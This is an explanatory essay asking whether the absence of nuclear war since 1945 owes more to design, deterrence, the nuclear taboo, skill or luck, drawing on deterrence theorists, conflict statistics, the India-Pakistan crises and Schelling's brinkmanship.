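# Whether humanity survived the nuclear age by design or by luck

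## What needs explaining, and what would count as design or luck?

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the eighty-one years since, even though nuclear-armed states have exploded many more in tests, lost some of the wars they fought, and come through several severe crises with one another. The political scientist Peter Katzenstein writes in *The Missiles of 1962* (2025) that this record would have astonished the experts of the late 1940s, who thought that civilisation might not last much longer.

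Scholars, military officers and former officials disagree about why humanity has survived the nuclear age. Some credit deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. Others point to a moral taboo on the bomb, to treaties, to safety devices inside the weapons, or to good judgement during a few crises. Some, including people who once helped to run the American arsenal, think the world was lucky. The answer matters because people can copy a design, but not luck, when they try to manage nuclear weapons or another dangerous technology such as advanced AI.

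### The weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge having them. The American arsenal grew first, and Katzenstein puts it at about 7,000 weapons in 1958, 20,000 in 1960 and 31,000 in 1967. The Soviet Union had about 200 in 1955 and roughly five times as many by 1960. In the 1980s the two countries together held about 70,000. The number fell sharply after the Cold War, to about 13,400 for all nine states in 2020.

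*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the world total had fallen to 12,187 warheads by January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantling. States had deployed 4,012 of the usable warheads with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. Russia and the United States own about 83 per cent of the usable warheads, while China has around 620 and North Korea perhaps 60.

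The total number of nuclear warheads still falls each year, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. The estimated number of usable warheads rose by about 130 over the year. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) forecasts that the total will probably start to rise as well in the coming years.

### From sensor to launch

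A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast can take much less. Both countries therefore watch for launches around the clock. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch and send a signal to a warning centre, where officers judge whether it is real. Ground radars can confirm it, but only after the missiles have climbed above the horizon. If the officers believe the alarm, they report it to senior commanders, who present it to the national leader along with the options for a response. If the leader orders a launch, missile crews check the codes sent with the order before they fire.

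The leader has little of the half hour left to decide. Benoît Pelopidas, who founded a research programme on nuclear weapons at Sciences Po in Paris, has put the leader's time at eight minutes in all. He was discussing a Soviet false alarm of 1983, in an interview that Pelopidas, Frozel Barros and Motta published as *Schelling, la dissuasion et la chance* (2019). Each minute that a duty officer spends doubting the warning leaves the leader one minute less to decide.

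The hurry comes from the option to launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed. Missiles in fixed silos are easy targets, and a leader who waits may lose them. A state has less reason to rush if it has a second-strike capability, meaning it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. States usually get this capability by hiding submarines at sea. The United States and Russia have such submarines but still keep their silo missiles on alert.

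Kristensen and Korda think that China still stores the vast majority of its warheads apart from their launchers, so it could not fire those warheads within minutes, though it may now have up to 34 deployed and is building an early-warning system. They also note that many nuclear command systems now use machine learning. Analysts' working assumption is that these systems use it mainly for support work, such as predictive maintenance and routine monitoring, and not for launch decisions.

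### Three things that did not happen

The phrase "no nuclear war" combines three facts that may have different causes. The great powers have not fought a direct, full-scale war with each other since 1945, which historians call the long peace. No state has used a nuclear weapon in any war since Nagasaki. And no nuclear weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident, although some have burned or fallen out of aircraft.

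These do not always go together. In May 2025 two nuclear-armed states, India and Pakistan, fought a brief armed conflict in which, SIPRI recounts, India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Both states took steps to avoid escalation. The Soviet Union lost its war in Afghanistan to an enemy without nuclear weapons, so fear of a nuclear reply from that enemy cannot explain why Moscow did not use its own. The threat of retaliation also cannot stop a bomb from going off when it falls out of a broken aeroplane. Unless the bomb was built not to go off in such an accident, the outcome depends on chance.

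So a good explanation of one fact may not explain another. Arms Control Wonk's *Why No Mushroom Clouds?* (2019) gives nuclear weapons part of the credit for two separate facts: nuclear-armed states have not fought major conventional wars, and they have not used nuclear weapons in their limited ones. The essay also warns that deterrence has failed often enough that nobody should count on it to prolong the record.

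Keeping the facts separate also resolves some apparent contradictions between well-informed people. *A Perfect Record*, from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), cites a former Air Force chief of staff who thought the possibility of an intercontinental missile launch without the president's authorisation was as close to zero as he could imagine. It also cites two former secretaries of defence, Robert McNamara and William Perry, who stressed the role of luck. All three could be right. The general was talking about a missile launched without orders. McNamara and Perry were talking about the whole history of non-use, including the danger that a president orders a launch on bad information or during a crisis.

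### Design, unplanned restraint, skill and luck

Most explanations of the record fall under one of four headings. Design means the measures people took to prevent nuclear war or an accidental explosion, such as an electronic lock that keeps a warhead from arming without the right code.

Unplanned restraint is a lasting cause of caution that nobody designed as a whole. Such causes include mutual fear and the nuclear taboo, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong whatever the military advantage. The Soviet war in Afghanistan may be an example of the taboo. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in his Nobel lecture that Soviet leaders did not treat the bomb as an option there, even while they were losing.

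Skill is good judgement by leaders or officers during a particular crisis or alarm. When President Kennedy learned in October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba, he began with a naval blockade and held military force in reserve, which left time to bargain. Luck is a good outcome that depended on something those responsible did not control and that could easily have gone otherwise. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who did not believe the false alarm of 1983, was on duty that night only because a colleague could not come.

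Some of these causes can be expected to last much longer than others. Locks work as long as someone maintains them and installs them on new weapons. The taboo can weaken without anyone deciding to drop it, and Katzenstein thinks it is fading along with the memory of Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis. Skilled officials take their skill with them when they leave office, and past luck gives no reason to expect more.

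### Why deterrence fits "design" badly

Deterrence looks at first like the clearest case of design. Governments paid for submarines and hardened silos so that their forces would survive an attack. From the late 1950s, Schelling and others worked out in theory what would keep the standoff stable. Making a deterrent threat believable also takes planning. As Pelopidas describes it in the interview, the threat depends on the opponent believing two promises at once: if you attack me, I will do you unacceptable damage, and if you don't, I will not attack you.

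But the planning covered only parts of the system. Each side built its own arsenal against the other's, and nobody had authority over both. The size of the American arsenal is some evidence of this. McNamara estimated in 1964 that about 400 weapons would kill a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy more than two-thirds of Soviet industry. Someone planning for deterrence alone might have stopped near that number, with a margin for losses. The United States already had tens of thousands and kept adding more. According to Katzenstein, the combined yield of American weapons in 1960 was three times larger than had been thought possible in American war games of the 1950s. Much of the theory also came late. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* was published in 1960, when the American stockpile had almost tripled in two years.

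Deterrence also depends on things that no government can arrange by itself. University of Chicago Magazine's *The nuclear gamble* describes nuclear weapons as an unparalleled force for peace, provided that leaders are rational, the military obeys orders, the weapons systems work as planned, and each state reads the other's intentions correctly. A government can work on the obedience of its own military and the reliability of its own weapons, but it has much less control over whether the enemy's leader is rational or how he interprets a military exercise near his border.

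It seems best, then, to count the planned parts of deterrence (the submarines, the command rules) as design, and the mutual fear that grew up around them as unplanned restraint. A defender of deterrence could object that many sound institutions, such as legal systems, also grew piecemeal, and nobody calls them accidents. That is partly fair, but legal systems improved because people could repair them where they failed. Trial and error is a poor way to develop a system of deterrence because, as Pelopidas points out, a single nuclear mistake could have consequences out of all proportion to it, whereas people can usually deal with each other again after other kinds of mistakes.

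### What Pelopidas means by luck

Former officials have talked about nuclear luck for decades. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state whom Kennedy consulted during the Cuban missile crisis, attributed its outcome to "plain dumb luck". General Lee Butler, who commanded the American nuclear forces around the end of the Cold War, spoke instead of divine providence. Scholars paid little attention to such remarks until Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, offered what he presents as the first distinctive definition of nuclear luck.

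In the interview a year earlier, he said that luck was at work when people got the outcome they wanted because of factors outside both the interaction between the two sides and the procedures for passing on information. Sometimes a person prevented a launch by breaking the rules. In other cases everyone followed the rules, and an equipment malfunction prevented the launch. CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*, a summary of his research project on the European Union's research website, likewise names technical failures and breaches of protocol as the kind of factor that averted catastrophe.

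Luck in Pelopidas's sense concerns what brought an outcome about, while probability concerns how often to expect it. Suppose a lock on a warhead fails once in ten thousand attempts. When it holds, luck has very little to do with it, because an engineer built it to hold. If a country rolls a die and goes to war only on a six, peace is likely, at five chances in six, but it would still be luck because nobody did anything to secure it. Someone can therefore believe both that nuclear war was improbable throughout the Cold War and that luck prevented it on a particular night.

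Pelopidas separates risk, where people know the possible outcomes and can estimate their probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot, and he places luck with uncertainty. He objects that writers on nuclear crises quote the participants on luck and then redescribe the same events as skilful risk management. He traces this habit to the expectation in security studies that authors will advise on handling the next crisis. Such advice is awkward to give if luck settled the last crisis, because the next may be one that nobody can handle.

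His definition is weak because it covers only control. If a faulty cable stopped a launch order that the next two officers in the chain would have refused to pass on anyway, the fault would have been outside everyone's control, but the world would not have been close to war. Luck, as defined above, therefore also requires that the outcome could easily have been different. Showing this takes a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some past event had gone differently, and counterfactuals are much harder to establish than the fact that a cable failed. The recollections of Acheson and Butler do not establish them, because the two men knew how the events felt from inside but could not observe what would have happened otherwise.

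### What evidence would separate the explanations

Design and luck can both be part of the explanation. Pelopidas himself, quoted by CORDIS, says that the world has avoided unwanted nuclear explosions not through the perfect success of deterrence "but also thanks to luck". If a safety switch and a sceptical officer were both necessary to stop a disaster, it would have happened if either had been missing, so it makes no sense to give one of them 60 per cent of the credit.

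The non-use of nuclear weapons cannot show how much each cause mattered, because it is compatible with all of them. *A limit to safety* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that believers in deterrence sometimes cite the absence of detonations as proof that they are right. It questions whether the past is a reliable guide to rare catastrophes, and whether anyone can control the weapons well enough, for long enough, to prevent every deliberate or inadvertent detonation.

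Better evidence has to come from the details of particular cases. Evidence of design would be a safeguard that stopped an accident in the way its makers intended, or a type of accident that became rarer after engineers changed the weapon. A malfunction that happens to block a launch does not count as evidence of design.

The useful records for explaining unplanned restraint are private discussions among leaders who could have used the bomb without much fear of a nuclear reply. Their restraint is evidence of a taboo if they refused even to consider using the bomb, but not if they weighed the consequences and decided it wasn't worth using. Pelopidas lists several other causes that would produce the same outward behavior as a taboo, including habit, bureaucratic inertia and an expectation that using the bomb would lead to trouble.

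Skill and luck are the hardest pair to separate. One test is whether the person had the facts right, since a decision that looks wise but rested on false information owes something to chance. Another is whether other trained officers would have made the same decision. If most would have, much of the credit belongs to the training, which is design. If few would have, the officer showed skill, and everyone else was lucky that this officer was on duty.

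All of this depends on knowing the cases, and governments keep many of them secret. The political scientist Andrew Bennett therefore expects any list of close calls to remain biased and incomplete. He still thinks a longer list would be worth having because it would set a minimum for estimates of the danger, since the true number of close calls is presumably higher than the number in public sources. He does not think case studies can produce precise estimates of past risk. OUPblog's *Nuclear risk analysis will not save us* is more pessimistic and calls nuclear risks effectively unmeasurable, but it grants that warhead locks and crisis hotlines may still reduce them. The two positions are fairly close, because an investigator can show that a particular lock prevented a particular explosion without knowing how likely a nuclear war was that year.

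## Did nuclear weapons keep the peace between the great powers?

Deterrence is the usual explanation for the long peace, a period that the historian John Lewis Gaddis named in a 1986 article. In a passage that International Policy Digest quotes, he wrote that the Cold War had produced "the longest period of stability in relations among the great powers" that the century had known. He did not claim that the period was peaceful for anyone else, and wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan killed millions of people during it.

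Gaddis gave nuclear weapons much of the credit for the peace, but he also wrote that the postwar states had "lucked into" an international system that no one had designed. Luck in this sense refers to how the system arose. The system then led states to act with restraint, which no one had planned.

### How certain costs could prevent a war

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that leaders start wars because they are optimistic, and rarely start one they expect to regret. Leaders can easily be optimistic when both sides have only conventional weapons, since nobody can be sure who will win until the fighting starts. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped for victory, though they thought their forces were about equal. Japan's plan in 1941 could succeed only if Germany beat the Soviet Union and the United States then lost the will to fight. Even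 a leader who feared defeat could expect it to come late and do limited damage.

Nuclear weapons remove this optimism because they make the worst outcome easy to predict. A country can lose at least as many cities as its enemy can deliver warheads. Its leader can see this without comparing armies or guessing which allies will stay loyal. He may not know whether he would lose two cities or ten, but he knows enough to stay out of the war. Waltz also thought that new technology would rarely make the outcome harder to predict. The British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906 because battleships fight each other, whereas a missile only has to survive an attack and then reach its target.

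In 1983, a group of Harvard scholars used the term "crystal ball effect" for the caution that leaders of nuclear-armed states feel because they know roughly what a nuclear war would do. The emperors of 1914 would probably have stepped back from war if a crystal ball had shown them Europe in 1918.

Nuclear weapons also reduce what a state can gain from war. The closer a state comes to winning something large from a nuclear-armed opponent, the more reason that opponent has to use its weapons. Only small gains are safe to take, and they are seldom worth a war. Territory also matters less for security, because a state that can retaliate does not need wide territory to absorb an invasion. Waltz concluded that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more states might make the world more peaceful.

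The argument assumes that leaders weigh costs sensibly and control their own forces. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of Waltz's later debate with the political scientist Scott Sagan, accuses Waltz of "rationalist fallacies". Sagan and other pessimists worried that military organisations might press for a preventive war, fail to build forces that could survive an attack, or have an accident. Avey (2023) recounts in *Just Like Yesterday?* that the historian Marc Trachtenberg noticed that such objections leave the theory intact in principle. If the faults lie in how governments build and run their arsenals, governments could correct them, and nuclear deterrence could then support a very stable peace.

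### The case that the bomb was irrelevant

In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), the political scientist John Mueller raised a different objection to the theory. Anyone who credits the bomb with preventing a third world war must assume that one would otherwise have happened, and Mueller saw little reason to expect it.

The Second World War killed about 50 million people, nearly all of them with conventional weapons, and the leaders who had lived through it did not need nuclear weapons to make them dread another. The memory of the First World War had not prevented the Second, but Mueller attributed this to a few major states that wanted to expand. After 1945 the only countries able to start a world war were the two biggest winners of the last one, and each was comfortably dominant in its own sphere. Soviet leaders hoped to spread communism, but preferred subversion and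 revolution to a direct attack on a strong opponent.

Mueller argued that even if Soviet leaders had wanted Western Europe, American industry would have deterred them. The United States had raised its industrial production by 15 per cent a year during the war and ended it with more than $90 billion in surplus war goods, when the whole federal budget for 1946 was about $60 billion. Stalin knew this capacity at first hand because the Americans had sent him 409,526 trucks, 1,966 locomotives and 16 million pairs of boots. A Soviet army that reached the Atlantic would have been in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, with large gains but no way to stop American war production.

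The Korean War also fits Mueller's case. Stalin at least acquiesced in North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, when the United States had a vast lead in atomic weapons, so that lead did not deter him. The war then showed both sides how easily a limited probe could grow into a much larger war. Mueller thinks fear of such escalation keeps great powers careful, even without the prospect of nuclear war. He wrote that a jump from the fiftieth floor is more frightening than a jump from the fifth, but that hardly anyone who enjoys life would do either.

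Thirty years later, Mueller (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, added evidence from the historian Vojtech Mastny, who had examined Warsaw Pact documents and found that all the Soviet-led alliance's war scenarios presumed an attack by NATO. This supports Mueller's view of what Soviet leaders wanted. It is weaker evidence about a world without the bomb, because the planners already faced an American nuclear arsenal.

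### Would anyone have expected a short war?

Robert Jervis replied to Mueller in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, published in the same issue of *International Security*. He agreed that the Soviet Union was basically satisfied, that Hitler had been exceptional, and that modern states had less to gain from war than their predecessors. But he did not think that conventional weapons could have had the same effect on leaders' decisions as nuclear weapons.

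One reason is that a conventional war can leave a winner. The Second World War destroyed the governments of Germany, Italy and Japan, but most of their people survived and many later prospered. The victors did better still, and Jervis thought that Soviet leaders might well have considered their new power and prestige worth the terrible losses. Neither side could think this after an all-out nuclear war. A government losing a conventional war can also negotiate before the damage becomes intolerable, whereas nuclear weapons could destroy a country within hours or days.

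His most important point is that nuclear weapons make it harder for states to be optimistic about winning a war quickly. Long conventional wars between great powers are ruinous, so states look for ways to make them short. Germany found one in 1940 and Israel found one in 1967. For many years most American officials believed that the Soviet Union could win a conventional war in Europe without heavy losses. Without nuclear weapons, each side would have kept looking for such a plan, and over several decades one of them might have convinced itself that it had one. American industry would then have been less of a deterrent than Mueller supposed, because the United States, once pushed off the continent, might have made peace instead of fighting its way back as it had in the Second World War.

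Jervis has the stronger argument. Mueller concedes that nuclear weapons could help if a "risk-acceptant, aggressive fanatic like Hitler" came to lead a major power, though he calls this extra insurance against an unlikely calamity. But one such leader was enough to start a world war in 1939. For contentment and bad memories alone to keep the peace for eighty years, no great power could have produced another, and people who had never seen a world war would have had to fear one as much as those who had. Mueller's explanation works best for the first years after 1945, when the memories were fresh and the Soviet Union had few nuclear weapons or none. After that, nuclear weapons probably made the peace depend less on who led the great powers.

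### Rival causes

Waltz gave half of the credit for the peace to nuclear weapons and half to bipolarity, the division of power between two states far stronger than the rest. Before 1914 a great power's safety depended on allies who might change sides, and it was often unclear who threatened whom. During the Cold War the two leading states relied mainly on themselves. The Soviet Union paid for over 90 per cent of its alliance's military spending in 1978, and the United States for about 60 per cent of NATO's, so no ally could upset the balance by leaving.

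Bipolarity ended when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Some scholars who had credited it with keeping the peace predicted that Europe would become more violent. Wars did follow in Yugoslavia and Ukraine, but the great powers have still not fought each other directly. Bipolarity may have helped keep the peace between them while it lasted, but it was evidently not necessary.

Trade is a poor explanation for why the United States and the Soviet Union didn't fight each other during the Cold War, because they traded very little. Gaddis counted their economic independence as a source of stability, since it gave them less to quarrel over. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though each was among the other's best customers. Trade more plausibly helps explain peace among the rich democracies, and perhaps between the United States and China.

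The falling value of territory is a broader explanation. Wealth now depends more on skills and machinery than on land, and Jervis notes that a conqueror can't gain much from a modern society without a great deal of cooperation from its people. This helps explain why France and Germany no longer fight, which French nuclear weapons alone can hardly explain. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that a great power may still go to war for land. The causes also overlap, since nuclear weapons are one reason states need less territory to be safe.

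### What the statistics can show

Robert Rauchhaus tested the theory with data in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009). He compared pairs of states year by year, according to whether both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. He controlled for other influences on war, such as distance, alliances, trade and form of government. War was far less likely between two nuclear-armed states and more likely when only one state had nuclear weapons. Pairs of nuclear-armed states also took more risks in disputes short of war.

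Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller disputed the claim that two nuclear-armed states are less likely to fight a war in *Questioning the Effects of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). They pointed out that earlier work implied such pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to do so, an implausibly large number. Estimates of this kind typically appear when a group in the data contains no wars at all. The estimated effect in an ordinary regression then grows without limit, because each increase fits the data slightly better. Using methods they considered more suitable, Bell and Miller found that nuclear-armed pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. When only one state had the bomb, low-level conflict was more common but war was not.

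This does not show that nuclear weapons have no effect. Nine nuclear-armed states make only 36 pairs, and many of those, such as Britain and France, would be at peace anyway. For most of the period since 1945 that scholars have studied, nuclear-armed states fought either no wars with each other or one, depending on whether the 1999 fighting at Kargil counts. States also tend to seek the bomb when they already have a dangerous rival, so some of the conflict between nuclear-armed pairs comes from rivalries that predate the weapons. Avey calls the statistical evidence mixed, and with so few cases it is likely to stay that way.

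The long peace may also be too short to need a special explanation. If great-power wars broke out at random, once every fifty years on average, the chance of eighty-one years without one would be *e*^(−81/50), or about 20 per cent, and the peace would look like ordinary good fortune. If they came every twenty-five years on average, the chance would be about 4 per cent, and the peace would look like the result of a real change. There have been too few great-power wars to tell which rate is right.

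Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, made a more careful test in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Nineteen of the largest quarter by battle deaths began before 1940, and only five began in the following 64 years. He then simulated histories in which the rate and typical sizes of wars never changed, and found that quiet periods like the one since 1945 were not unusual. Clauset calculated that the postwar pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be a statistically significant trend.

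Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb reached a similar conclusion in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), which analyzes about two thousand years of armed conflict. A few enormous wars account for so many of the deaths that the average over any ordinary stretch of history understates the danger. The gaps between the largest wars are also long, so seven decades without one are weak evidence that the risk has fallen.

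Neither result refutes deterrence. Both datasets include many wars that were not between great powers, and a test that needs two centuries to detect a fall in the danger could easily miss a real one. Clauset said that his findings did not rule out the mechanisms others had proposed. But the statistics do show that the length of the peace alone does not justify confidence. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* likewise remarks that "we don't really know why we have never had a thermonuclear war".

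### The stability-instability paradox

Even if nuclear weapons prevent large wars, they may encourage smaller ones. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that two states will feel freer to fight at lower levels if both know that neither can disarm the other in a first strike. He thought these levels could include conventional war and even a limited use of nuclear weapons. Each state can rely on its arsenal to deter an all-out attack, because the other side will not risk its own destruction over a border post. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox.

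India and Pakistan provide the best test, since they share a disputed border and have fought each other before and after getting the bomb. Each tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. By the following spring, Pakistani soldiers, whom their government passed off as Kashmiri militants, had crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain posts near the town of Kargil. India fought for about two months to drive them out, using infantry, artillery and aircraft, and lost more than 500 soldiers. The Indian government ordered its forces not to cross the line. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed to withdraw after meeting President Clinton in Washington on 4 July 1999.

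Both halves of the paradox seem to be present. Bell, in a later book that Avey reviews, argues that a stronger nuclear posture emboldened Pakistan, and the fighting stayed small. Pakistan had also sent infiltrators into Kashmir in 1965, long before either country had the bomb, so it did not need nuclear weapons to try the move. But India, which sent its army across the international border towards Lahore in 1965, would not cross even the Line of Control in 1999. Nuclear caution is a plausible reason, though India also wanted to keep American diplomatic support.

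The political scientist Paul Kapur has argued that Pakistan's reasoning was the reverse of what the paradox implies. If a nuclear war had seemed very unlikely whatever happened, India could have used its stronger conventional army to hit back hard. Pakistan's plan made sense only if India feared that a larger war might turn nuclear. On this reading, a safer nuclear balance would have left Pakistan more exposed. Kapur's account better explains the motives of the weaker side, while Snyder's fits two states of roughly equal strength.

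The fighting of May 2025 went further. Gunmen had killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any involvement. On 7 May India struck what it described as militant camps, some of them in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. The two countries then fought with aircraft, missiles and drones until a ceasefire on 10 May. The targets eventually included the Pakistani bases that, according to SIPRI, probably have nuclear roles.

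In 2025, neither India nor Pakistan sent an army across the border, and the fighting lasted four days. Both facts are fair evidence for deterrence. But India has gone further in each of these crises. It stayed on its own side of the Line of Control in 1999, bombed a site inside Pakistan in 2019, and hit air bases across Pakistan in 2025. If the two governments conclude from each crisis that they can go a little further in the next, they may discover what would provoke a nuclear response only after they have done it.

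### The critics of the nuclear revolution

The theory of the nuclear revolution extends Waltz's argument beyond the absence of war. If neither side can win a nuclear war, extra warheads are useless, allies and bases matter less, and challenging the status quo is close to irrational, so arms races should stop and crises should become rare. Avey reviews four books published in 2020 and 2021, by Bell, Francis Gavin, Brendan Green, and Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. All four start from the fact that governments have not behaved this way.

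Lieber and Press think that states had sound reasons to compete in nuclear arms, and they don't attribute the competition to stupidity or to generals who wanted bigger budgets. An arsenal's ability to survive an attack varied during the Cold War with the weapons and the country, and they argue that better sensors and more accurate missiles are once again making forces easier to find and destroy. A small arsenal may keep the peace, but once a war has begun, the enemy has a strong motive to destroy it in a massive strike. Large forces also reassured America's allies, who might otherwise have built their own bombs.

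The critics argue that governments built more warheads than deterrence required in order to gain an advantage. Green shows that American presidents even used arms control talks to limit the weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead while protecting those in which the United States was. Governments designed much of their nuclear policy in these years for competition, and the peace that came with it was partly a by-product.

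All of the critics accept that nuclear weapons make a major war less likely. Avey finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of what they say. If the theory they criticize is wrong about arms races, alliances and crises, it is not obvious why anyone should trust it about peace. Gavin even argues that nuclear weapons generated the most dangerous crises of the Cold War, including those over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. If he is right, nuclear weapons do not deserve full credit for the safe end of crises they helped cause.

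### What a threat cannot prevent

Deterrence works on people who are deciding whether to attack. It explains well why no Soviet or American leader deliberately started a war against the other country, and fairly well why India and Pakistan have kept their wars short. It cannot stop an accidental explosion, and it is little help against a false alarm, because a leader who believes enemy missiles are already in the air thinks deterrence has failed.

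Jervis, one of the best defenders of the view that nuclear weapons kept the peace, limited his claim to "sensible" decision-makers and allowed that war could still come through inadvertence, loss of control or irrationality. Mueller's explanation, that the great powers were content with the status quo, has the same gap, since a contented power can also mistake a false alarm for an attack. Mueller writes that either "we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated". He is partly right about the risk of a planned attack, but the Soviet Union's satisfaction with its borders did not make its warning satellites more reliable.

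Nuclear weapons may also have prolonged the risk of such accidents. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The New Cold War History* (1998) suggests that they stabilised the Cold War but probably also prolonged it. If so, they gave some protection against deliberate war but added years in which two large arsenals were ready to fire.

Governments may find it hard to remove the risk of nuclear accidents while keeping the threat that deters war. Leaders of nuclear-armed states avoid even small fights with each other partly because they fear losing control of them. Avey points out that eliminating this danger would undermine mutual deterrence, while too much of it would lead to nuclear war.

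## Does deterrence itself depend on chance?

A nuclear threat has to be believable to work, and many are not easy to believe. If Soviet missiles had destroyed American cities, an American president might well have struck back. But Washington also promised to use nuclear weapons to defend its allies, against an opponent who could then destroy the United States. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) recall in *Out of the Loop*, a study of automated nuclear threats, that French President Charles de Gaulle doubted whether the Americans would "trade New York for Paris". Keeping the promise could have amounted to national suicide, so an opponent might treat it as a bluff.

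Thomas Schelling argued that a leader who cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still threaten to do something that might start one by accident. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

### Two climbers on a cliff

Schelling pictured two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would die. But one can step closer to the edge or dance on loose gravel, and the climber who can bear less danger will eventually give in. Brinkmanship means pressing an opponent in this way, by raising a shared risk of a war that neither side fully controls.

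Governments do the same when they put bombers on alert or send warships close to an enemy's. Schelling thought the purest real example was a fighter pilot "buzzing" another aircraft, flying close enough to risk a collision. Leaders can also fight a small war that might grow. In October 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy wrote to NATO's supreme commander that the Soviets would not believe in the nuclear deterrent unless they saw that NATO was ready to fight at a lower level, with all the risks of escalation. He admitted in the same letter that the allies only partly controlled when and how widely nuclear weapons would be used.

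A simple model shows how such a contest ends. Let *G* be what a state expects to gain by holding firm instead of conceding, *D* the cost of a nuclear war, and *p* the chance that holding firm leads to a war nobody can stop. The state holds firm as long as

*G* > *p* × *D*

or, put differently, as long as *p* is smaller than *G*/*D*. If *D* is fifty times *G*, the state will accept a risk of up to 2 per cent. A rival with three times as much to gain, and the same fear of war, will accept up to 6 per cent. When the danger passes 2 per cent, the first state backs down.

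In the model, the outcome depends on how much each side cares about the dispute. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig has argued that the size of the arsenals matters too, because a state with superior forces expects to suffer less in a war. In the model, that state has a smaller *D* and is therefore willing to take greater risks. His argument is weaker if both sides can still retaliate after any attack, since neither can then expect to escape disaster.

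If both governments knew how much risk of nuclear war the other would accept, the one willing to accept less would concede at once, and neither would have to come close to war. In practice each has to guess, and each has a reason to pretend it cares more than it does, so they raise the risk to find out who will give way.

### Why the danger has to be real

Suppose that each crisis carries a 2 per cent chance of uncontrolled war before one side backs down. The chance of getting through twenty independent crises without such a war is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, so the cumulative risk is about 33 per cent. After fifty crises it would be about 64 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and the real risk per crisis may be much higher or lower.

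A government might hope to fake the danger instead of creating it. President Nixon tried this in 1969, when he wanted North Vietnam to think he was angry and obsessed enough to do anything to end the war, an idea he called the madman theory. Eighteen B-52 bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons flew towards Soviet airspace, turned away and circled nearby. The bluff failed, and a North Vietnamese official later explained that Hanoi could see American troops leaving, so Nixon had less and less force to threaten it with. But the flights were still risky. Untrained crews loaded the weapons at one base, and two bombers flew so close together that a classified Air Force report called the operation unsafe.

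Brinkmanship works only if the danger is real, so its successes depend partly on luck. Surviving one crisis with a 2 per cent chance of war takes very little luck, but a run of twenty such crises could easily have ended in war, and none of the participants controlled whether it did.

Deterrence depends most on chance when a state uses its arsenal to protect an ally or to win a dispute. The threat to answer a nuclear attack on one's own country depends on it less, because that threat is easier to believe and hidden submarines support it without anyone having to raise the risk of war.

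### Where the chance comes from

In 1985, Robert Powell, another political scientist, pointed to a difficulty in Schelling's theory. If leaders control events and never choose a suicidal general war, they will stop every limited step before it becomes one. Then nothing is left to chance, and the threat shouldn't frighten anyone. Any real danger has to come from accidents or someone acting irrationally.

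Even if a nuclear weapon went off by mistake, a nuclear war would begin only if a leader decided to retaliate. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), by the political scientists Pauly and McDermott, starts from this point. Schelling described the brink as a curved slope, on which a climber may slip and keep falling. Pauly and McDermott compare it to a series of ledges. A climber who falls lands on the next ledge down, perhaps injured, and can still choose whether to climb back up or jump.

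On their account, chance enters through the leader's choice, because nobody can be sure what a frightened, humiliated or furious person will do in a crisis. During the 1973 Middle East war, Henry Kissinger warned the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that Washington would not accept Soviet troops in the region. Dobrynin replied that people in Moscow "have become so angry, they want troops". Anger may lead a government to carry out a threat it would otherwise drop. The wish for revenge also helps explain why people believe a country would retaliate after its own destruction, when retaliation could no longer save anything.

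A leader can also decide calmly but on false information, such as a mistaken missile warning. Or someone else may make the decision, such as an officer with delegated authority to fire, or an enemy whose unannounced limit was crossed in a small war.

Irrationality has limited use as a tactic, however. An opponent who believes that a leader is truly mad has no reason to give in, because the leader might attack anyway. The threat works only if the opponent believes that the leader might attack if defied and that giving in would prevent it.

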